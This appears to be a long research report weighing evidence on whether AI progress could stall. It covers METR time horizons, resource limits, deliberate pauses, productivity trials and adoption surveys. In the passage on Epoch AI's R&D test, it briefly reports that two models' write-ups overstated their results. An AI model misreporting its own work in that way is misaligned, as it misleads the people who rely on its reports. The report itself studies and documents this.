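The trend in the table is the line for reasoning models that Epoch AI fitted to the records up to June 2026. People who judged GPT-5 in 2025 did not have this line, and it was fitted partly to GPT-5. Only the November row tests the line on a later model.

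### Time horizons

METR's measure does not depend on combining benchmarks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. The usual reliability is 50%. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates success to length:

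P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's probability of success is one half. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4<sup>1/β</sup>, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes about five doublings, or one every four months. This comparison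 is rough because METR has since added new and harder tasks.

Other data give similar rates. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different benchmark, and a language model's guesses of how long tasks take humans instead of measured times. It found that time horizons doubled about every five months up to February 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months.

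Critics dispute what these numbers show. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR compared the models with a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them, few penalize mistakes, and none involves working with other agents. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low bar and that software tasks are not general intelligence. He also attributes much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters. If tools explained all of it, the models themselves might have stalled while the software around them improved. OpenAI's pretraining figures are evidence against this, at least for OpenAI, because they measure how well the model predicts code without tools.

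Naam compares METR's benchmark with real work, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their agents succeed at tasks set by their own staff. After adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam finds that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the benchmark had predicted.

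This is strong evidence that METR's hours do not translate into hours of ordinary work, but it is not evidence of a stall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In a more detailed breakdown, the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves models to users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise is approximate, but a doubling by October would have been unlikely if progress had stalled in March.

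### Why the measurements are getting worse

AI models become harder to measure precisely as they improve. When METR (2026) revised its test in January, it raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the others. A month later, METR's progress report (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Better precision would be expensive, because timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

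A test on which models already score near the maximum can show a plateau when there is none. An interval as wide as 5 to 66 hours could hide a real pause of several months, but is unlikely to hide one of several years.

The tests also favour work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found its evidence of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by rewarding correct answers, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

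AI models still get some simple questions wrong. Google researchers (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the errors concerned images. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models got the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) wrong in all three runs, before its makers added GPT-6 Astra. The share was 62% for counting questions.

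These results measure the models at one date, so they don't show a trend. They matter more for condition 2, since a model that fails one easy question in seven still needs someone to check its work. Reliability could in principle stall while models became able to do harder tasks, and detecting that would require repeating tests like these every year.

### Computing power, electricity and data

Progress could also stop for lack of resources. Hobbs and colleagues reported that training costs have grown by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, a successor to a $1 billion training run in 2025 would cost about $170 billion in 2030. Investors might refuse to pay for such runs long before any physical limit applied.

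The physical limits on scaling up AI training seem to lie around 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that developers could run a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Electricity and chip production were the tightest constraints. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for the power industry, estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, compared with the roughly one gigawatt that a large nuclear reactor supplies.

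Text may run out sooner. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Results so far show little sign of this limit. OpenAI's pretraining improved fastest in 2026, the first year of that window, and reasoning training relies more on problems with checkable answers than on new text.

Reaching one of these limits would probably slow progress before stopping it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, models the effect of slower growth in computing power. It assumes that better algorithms also depend on computing power, because researchers need it for experiments. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and given this, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If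 computing power grew half as fast, time horizons that doubled every 3.6 months would double every 7.2 months instead. Using OpenAI's projections of its own computing power, the paper found that AI models would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implied.

A delay of that size would disappoint investors badly, but it would not satisfy condition 1 because the models would keep improving during it. The proportionality also fails if developers find better methods without more computing power.

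### New ideas, and whether AI can supply them

Nobody can count the methods that remain undiscovered. In 2024, reasoning replaced pretraining as the main source of gains. That shift depended on an idea, and a future stall might begin because nobody finds another such idea in time. Such a stall would be much less likely if AI could do research itself.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents cannot yet do so. The study gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

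The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways. The experiments covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

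In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, which makes their scores hard to interpret. The AI company Prime Intellect let several models work on a training problem without internet access and found large differences in how well they chose and ran experiments. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method.

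AI can speed up research without inventing anything, because engineering takes up much of researchers' time. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks inside the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this.

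Other explanations of the acceleration give AI a smaller role. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. OpenAI attributes its faster pretraining gains mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If money is the main cause, a loss of funding would slow progress more than METR's estimate suggests. The failed research tests are weaker evidence of a stall than they first appear, because human researchers produced most of the gains since 2012 and are still working.

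### Stopping on purpose

Companies or governments could also halt development deliberately. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended, while smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

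Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes a proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki that companies agree on a limit, measured partly by log-perplexity, and pause there until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring their models. Companies may struggle to agree on a common number because they use different data and split text into tokens differently.

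Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced development. It has not become law. On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the danger. An American law or court order would not bind developers in China, so it could produce a ten-year stall only if other governments took similar steps.

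People are calling for a halt because they think progress is too fast. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that developers build superintelligence in 2027 at not far below 50%, and writes that he has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well.

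A halt imposed because of such fears, even exaggerated ones, would count against condition 2. Amodei's delay and Pachocki's limits would also leave current models in service, so customers could keep paying for them. The Sanders bill might take them out of service, since Reason magazine argues that its definitions would criminalise AI systems already in use.

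## Controlled trials of what existing models add to work

In a controlled trial, researchers give an AI tool to some workers, withhold it from others and compare the results. If the tool is assigned at random, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference between them is probably the tool's effect. Trials are a good way to judge condition 2 because the model changes little or not at all while a trial runs, so the result estimates what that model would be worth if no better one followed.

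These estimates are probably too low for a stall that began in December 2026. Trials take months to run and often longer to publish, so most results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and the models available when the stall began would be much better. The way people worked in the trials is more realistic. In Hobbs and colleagues' stall scenario, people in 2030 still have to write detailed prompts, supply context and review the output, much as the workers in most of these trials did.

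### Programming

The largest software experiments tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as the developer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, which gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, the bundles of changes that developers submit for colleagues to review. Developers who took up Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%.

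The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The estimate from its poor data was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including that experiment lowers the combined gain to 21%. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the changes, but the share of builds (attempts to compile the code) that succeeded at Accenture fell by 17%. Between 30% and 40% of developers never tried Copilot, although trying it would have cost them almost nothing.

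Code written quickly may be harder to change later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, and those who used an AI assistant had a 30.7% shorter median time. AI use was not randomly assigned in this phase. Participants who already preferred working with AI used it and the rest did not, so the figure may partly reflect differences between the people.

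The second phase was a proper randomised trial. New developers received code from the first phase and extended it without AI. Those who received code written with AI took about as long as the others, and the quality of their finished code did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence against the fear that code written with AI causes problems later, since each person made one set of changes to one application, whereas dozens of people may change a company's software over ten years.

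In early 2025 researchers at METR found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each. The tasks came from large open-source projects to which the developers had contributed for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

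S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

where a negative value means that AI saves time. S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

Developers were free to stop using the AI if they noticed it was slowing them down, yet they used it in most of the cases where the coin flip allowed it. This supports the sceptic's claim that users do not know their own net gain, and it weakens any argument based on how helpful people feel the tools are.

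METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code were spreading. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, the estimated change in completion time with AI was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the 47 new developers, it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero.

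METR considers these data unreliable because the developers who expected most from AI did not take part. A growing share refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves, although the pay cut from $150 probably also put some off. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, in case they were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates.

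*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving, so the developers had some idea of where AI helps. A similar bias may have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalled holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later.

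The table puts the software results on one scale, the change in time per task. For Cui and colleagues, whose developers finished 26% more tasks, the change is 1 ÷ 1.26 − 1, or −21%, if the developers worked the same hours on tasks of the same size. Becker and colleagues doubt this kind of assumption because AI might lead developers to split the same work into more pull requests.

| Study | Tools | Change in time per task | Interval |
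|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | −21% | −32% to −6% |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase (not randomised) | AI assistants, late 2024 | −31% (median) | – |
| Becker and colleagues | AI code editor, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, returning developers | Agents and editors, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, new developers | Agents and editors, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

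Over an eight-hour day, an 18% saving is 86 minutes and a 4% saving is 19 minutes. If a heavy user of coding agents values their time at $1 a minute, they have to save about 20 minutes to cover a day's tokens. A 4% saving would roughly break even, before counting errors. If METR is right that its estimates are too low, most such users come out ahead.

### Medicine

The trial with the firmest result tested a much narrower kind of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. According to HealthDay (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software rated each scan for risk, sent the high-risk ones to two radiologists and the rest to one,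 and gave the radiologists advice as they read.

With AI, the radiologists found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI (about 82 cases) and 1.76 without (about 93). This 12% difference is small enough to be chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI was no worse on this measure, and they did. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

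The rise in detection may overstate the benefit to patients, because screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence, but that result is less certain. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues as also finding fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics in the AI group, which suggests that some of the extra cancers detected would have caused harm.

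Doctorow argued that safe use of AI in radiology must add to the cost, because a radiologist has to do the whole job and then consider the software's output. In the Swedish trial, the software replaced one of two human readings for many scans, so the radiologists did less work and found more cancers. A hospital with one radiologist per scan, like the one in Doctorow's example, has no second reading to drop, so the trial doesn't refute his argument for such hospitals.

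The benefit also depends on the setting the software is tuned for. In an earlier experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 scans, half of which showed cancer. The AI was calibrated for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists caught 75% of the cancers with AI and 81% without it, but they raised fewer false alarms with it.

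MASAI is strong evidence that a fixed AI system can be worth its cost, but it helps little in judging frontier models. The trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software it used, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network, a kind of model that recognises patterns in images. Transpara cannot generate text. The Swedish result would stand even if every large language model disappeared, and it does not bear on Doctorow's sceptical view of those models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also finds the strongest evidence of benefit in image tasks, namely breast screening and colonoscopy.

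Language models have so far improved clinicians' work, but there is no clear proof that patients recover better. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patient visits at 16 primary clinics in Kenya. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, checked clinicians' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with guidance when yellow or red marked a possible problem. Six Kenyan family doctors graded the notes and judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans.

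Treatment failures, such as deaths and symptoms that did not clear up, were 23% less common with the tool, but they were so rare in both groups that the difference could be due to chance. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the study, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to tell whether the tool reduces treatment failures. The tool costs four cents a patient, so the AI for a trial of that size would cost less than $6,000, and almost all of the expense would be recruiting and following the patients. At that price, the tool would be worth running even if it prevented very few failures.

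Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a trial by Lukac and colleagues of two AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. The effect on documentation time was mixed, and some measures of burnout improved, but the notes contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

A smaller Stanford study, which had no control group, found a gap like the one METR found between the time people thought AI saved them and the measured time. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that 11 hospital doctors received draft discharge summaries from a system running Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks. More than 65% of them thought it saved time, and nearly a third put the saving above 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically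 significant. The doctors' average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, although two of the ten who answered the survey felt more burnt out than before.

### Offices and classrooms

The familiar figures for office work come from older models and are only a starting point. Cui and colleagues cite gains of 12% to 25% for Boston Consulting Group consultants on 18 tasks that imitated their daily work, and 14% for customer support agents who had an AI assistant. The 14% figure is less reliable than a trial result because the company introduced the assistant in stages and did not randomise. Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* notes that the less experienced agents gained the most.

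*Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 128 employees of a multinational industrial company. Each did three kinds of task: finding information, packaging existing knowledge for others, and creating something new. People with AI were faster at all three. Their packaging and creative work was also better, with the largest improvement among the weaker performers. When they had to find information, their answers were worse and varied more in quality from person to person.

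That negative result concerns one of the uses that Marcus and McNamee thought economically compelling in 2023. A plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that people can judge a draft by reading it, but someone who asks for a fact usually doesn't know enough to tell whether the answer is right.

AI also lets people do work they haven't been trained for. Brosch, Langer and colleagues' *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned access to AI among 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. AI raised performance on tasks beyond their curriculum by 26 to 31 percentage points. Immediately afterwards, apprentices with AI understood the task no worse than those without it.

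Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a similar trial with 573 BCG consultants, who received ChatGPT and some training before attempting data science problems outside their skills. They scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, though not as high as professional data scientists. Afterwards, the consultants were no better than the control group at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

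### Why the results conflict

Much of the variation comes from how well people work without AI. At Microsoft, the estimated gains were larger for junior developers, who were also more likely to adopt the tool. The German apprentices tended to gain most on the tasks where they did worst without AI. METR's first 16 developers were much more experienced, with about 1,500 earlier contributions each to the project they were working on. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, and they reported that it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. Borg and colleagues mention an exception, a Google trial in which senior developers gained more than juniors.

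Evidence is mixed on whether people benefit more from AI when they are more skilled at using it. Apprentices with above-average knowledge of AI generally gained more from it, and the habitual AI users in the first phase of Borg and colleagues' study had an estimated speedup of 55.9%. But METR's developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

Checking was part of the slowdown that METR measured. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds and found that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent the time they saved, and more, writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing them and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time. In the net-gain formula, t₁ was larger than t₀ even without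 counting errors that slipped through. Participants in Borg and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, worked on a web application that was unfamiliar to them and had no private knowledge of it that the assistant lacked.

The age of the model probably matters too. Tools changed a good deal between METR's two experiments, and the estimated effect moved from a slowdown to a likely speedup. But the ten developers who came back were those willing to do half their tasks without AI, and they were earning a third of their former pay. METR believes the tools had improved mainly because of its interviews with participants, but developers had misjudged the direction of the effect only months earlier.

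Studies also measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 distinct measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can support productivity but that the evidence does not yet allow a simple answer for every setting. This matters less for condition 2, since good evidence of a gain in a few large kinds of work is enough to show that the condition is false.

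### What trials leave out

The three company trials that Cui and colleagues analysed lasted between two and eight months. Testing lasting use would take years, and control groups willing to work without AI for that long are getting hard to find. Microsoft ended its Copilot experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group were asking for the tool. METR lost volunteers in 2025 because they also wanted to use AI.

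Short trials cannot detect a slow loss of skill. Brosch and colleagues tested the apprentices' understanding straight after the task, when they were most likely to have retained it. An apprentice who relies on AI for five years might never learn what a colleague without it has to learn, and would then be worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. The loss of expertise among endoscopists that Doctorow cites points to the same risk.

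Most trials also add AI to an existing job and time the same tasks as before. Becker and colleagues fixed each task in advance so that AI could not change what counted as finished. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes work that people would attempt only with AI. Some developers told METR that they now chose different kinds of task to suit the agents. A gain on one task can also be lost at a later stage. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a Harvard study in which developers wrote 30% more code but did not finish significantly more software, because reviewing the code took longer. Trials of individual workers cannot show how such delays add up across a firm or an economy.

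### Which gains would outlast a stall

If AI progress stalled, a gain would last if it came from something the model does each time, but would fade if it came from enthusiasm for a new tool. The Swedish screening result is the first kind. The radiologists used software from 2021 and 2022 to screen tens of thousands of women, and the result didn't require a better version. The software would need maintenance to keep working as X-ray machines and the population change.

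The BCG consultants' gains would probably last as well. They learned nothing they could use without ChatGPT, so they would need it again for the next data science problem and would still have a reason to pay for it. The faster drafting that Klier measured should last too, since reports will need packaging as much in 2036 as in 2026.

The improvements in burnout are the results most likely to be partly due to novelty. Ten weeks is a short time to judge a change in mood, and the Stanford study had no control group. Doctors might also get used to the relief, or their hospitals might fill the freed time with more patients. Developers have already been wrong once in believing that AI made them faster. But people also pay to make work less tiring. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, and most of them kept using Cursor after the first study. If they were still paying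 for it ten years later, that would count as lasting use even if it saved them no time.

Cui and colleagues examined whether Copilot's effect changed over time. Their non-randomised estimates suggest that it grew as developers learned to use the tool, whereas a novelty effect would have faded, but the randomised data were too noisy to confirm this.

The slowdown in METR's first trial is weak evidence about the effects of a stall beginning now, because better models have since become available. A stall would most threaten gains that depend on current knowledge. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at one of the Kenyan clinics, told NPR that the tool helps staff remember protocols and new guidelines. A model that is not retrained would lack later guidelines unless someone supplied them with each request.

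## Records of how AI is used and what it has produced

Trials measure a few hundred or a few thousand people who agreed to take part. Records of ordinary use cover far more people, most of whom chose the tools themselves. These records have no control group, so they are better evidence of how people use AI than of how much they benefit from it. They are relevant to condition 2, that existing models are not worth their running cost, and condition 5, that the results people have already produced with AI have little value.

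### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, and its chief executive repeated the figure on stage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 900 million in late February 2026. CTV News reports that OpenAI had expected to pass one billion earlier in the year but faced stronger competition. Google's competing Gemini app has reached one billion monthly users, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). The two figures can't be added together, because monthly users are a looser measure than weekly ones and many people use both apps.

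Fewer firms than individuals use AI, and the firms are harder to count. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% had done so from December 2025 to May 2026. A government working paper summarised by TechInformed puts the share at just over 21% in the second quarter. The Week's *The AI bubble* reports 25% in October, up from 13% a year earlier, but doesn't name the survey.

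If the October figure is from the Census Bureau, the near-doubling is misleading. In November 2025 the bureau changed its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped at once. Poleg's *Firms using AI* charts the two wordings as separate series for this reason. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the share rose 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which puts it at just under 10% on the old wording. On the new wording it was about 18% at the end of the year. A rise from 18% to 25% in ten months is growth of about 40%.

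The share of firms using AI has risen since late 2025 on an unchanged survey question. That is enough to answer a claim that was common a year ago, that business adoption had flattened. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* made this argument in late 2025, and estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11%. Firms have also predicted their own use well. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about that many were using it by then.

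The UK's Office for National Statistics found that, among firms with ten or more staff, the share using AI rose from 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. A separate government survey found that 16% of businesses used AI in 2025 and 32% in 2026, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026).

Estimates of AI use vary widely with who answers the survey and how researchers weight the answers. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because larger firms are more likely to use AI. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ over half the workforce. Allen compares the Census figures with a survey of workers and another of senior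 executives. For the eurozone, The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* reports a European Central Bank (ECB) survey of about 20,000 people.

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, counted equally | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | May 2026 | 20% | US Census Bureau |
| US executives | Workforce employed at firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
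| US workers | Workers who use generative AI in their job | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers | Workers who used it daily in the previous week | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| UK firms with 10 or more staff | Firms that use at least one AI technology | June 2026 | 35% | ONS |
| Eurozone workers | Workers who use AI | 2026 | 52% | The Brussels Times |

The 78% is an upper limit on the share of American workers who could have AI at work, and the 12% is closer to the share who depend on it. Allen points out that executives may also feel some pressure to report that their firms use AI.

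### What free use proves

Most of these people pay nothing. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users, about one in 18. Google does not disclose how many Gemini users pay, and Free Press Journal's *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever* attributes part of the app's growth to its integration into Search, Workspace and Android. Using a feature that came with a phone is much weaker evidence of AI's value than paying $7.99 a month for Google's cheapest plan.

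Free use shows that people think the answers are worth their time, although some use may harm them, as the US states that sued OpenAI in 2026 allege. But use will last only if somebody pays the running cost, and free use doesn't show that anyone would.

Light users cost little to serve. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a week, each with 2,000 tokens of input (including the earlier conversation) and 500 of output. At DeepInfra's November price for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, serving this person costs about $4 a year. A subscriber on a $7.99 monthly plan pays $96 a year. If there are 17 free users for every subscriber, the free users cost $69, which leaves $27 for the subscriber's own use and for staff. The usage figures are invented, the subscription price is Google's, and the ratio of free users to subscribers is OpenAI's. Pictures or long reasoning would cost more, but a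 company could probably cover a shortfall on this scale with advertisements or a limit on free questions, so the free service could continue after investors stop paying for it.

A large total can also hide high turnover. If 300 million people tried ChatGPT each year and gave up within months, the total could keep rising until there were no new people left to try it. The American worker survey suggests that this isn't happening at work. Of those who used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, 86% had used it in the previous week. Over the previous year, the number of daily users grew by 32% and the number of users overall by 31%. If many people had tried the tools and lost interest, the number of regular users would have grown more slowly than the total.

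Use is shallow in most firms. Among British firms that use AI and have ten or more staff, only 10% told the ONS they use it extensively, and the average number of AI technologies per firm has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023. ABC Money reports that 14% of UK businesses consider AI tools to be of high or critical importance. OpenAI's products show the same pattern. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese technology report, puts weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office work and programming, at more than 35 million, about 3% of the number using ChatGPT.

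Some firms are moving towards more demanding uses of AI. ANI's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 small businesses whose owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of AI users who used it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42%, while the share who used it for marketing copy fell from 74% to 65%. Marketing copy was one of the few uses Marcus had expected to last. These owners are not typical of small business, and only 18% of the AI users among them had fully built AI into their core operations.

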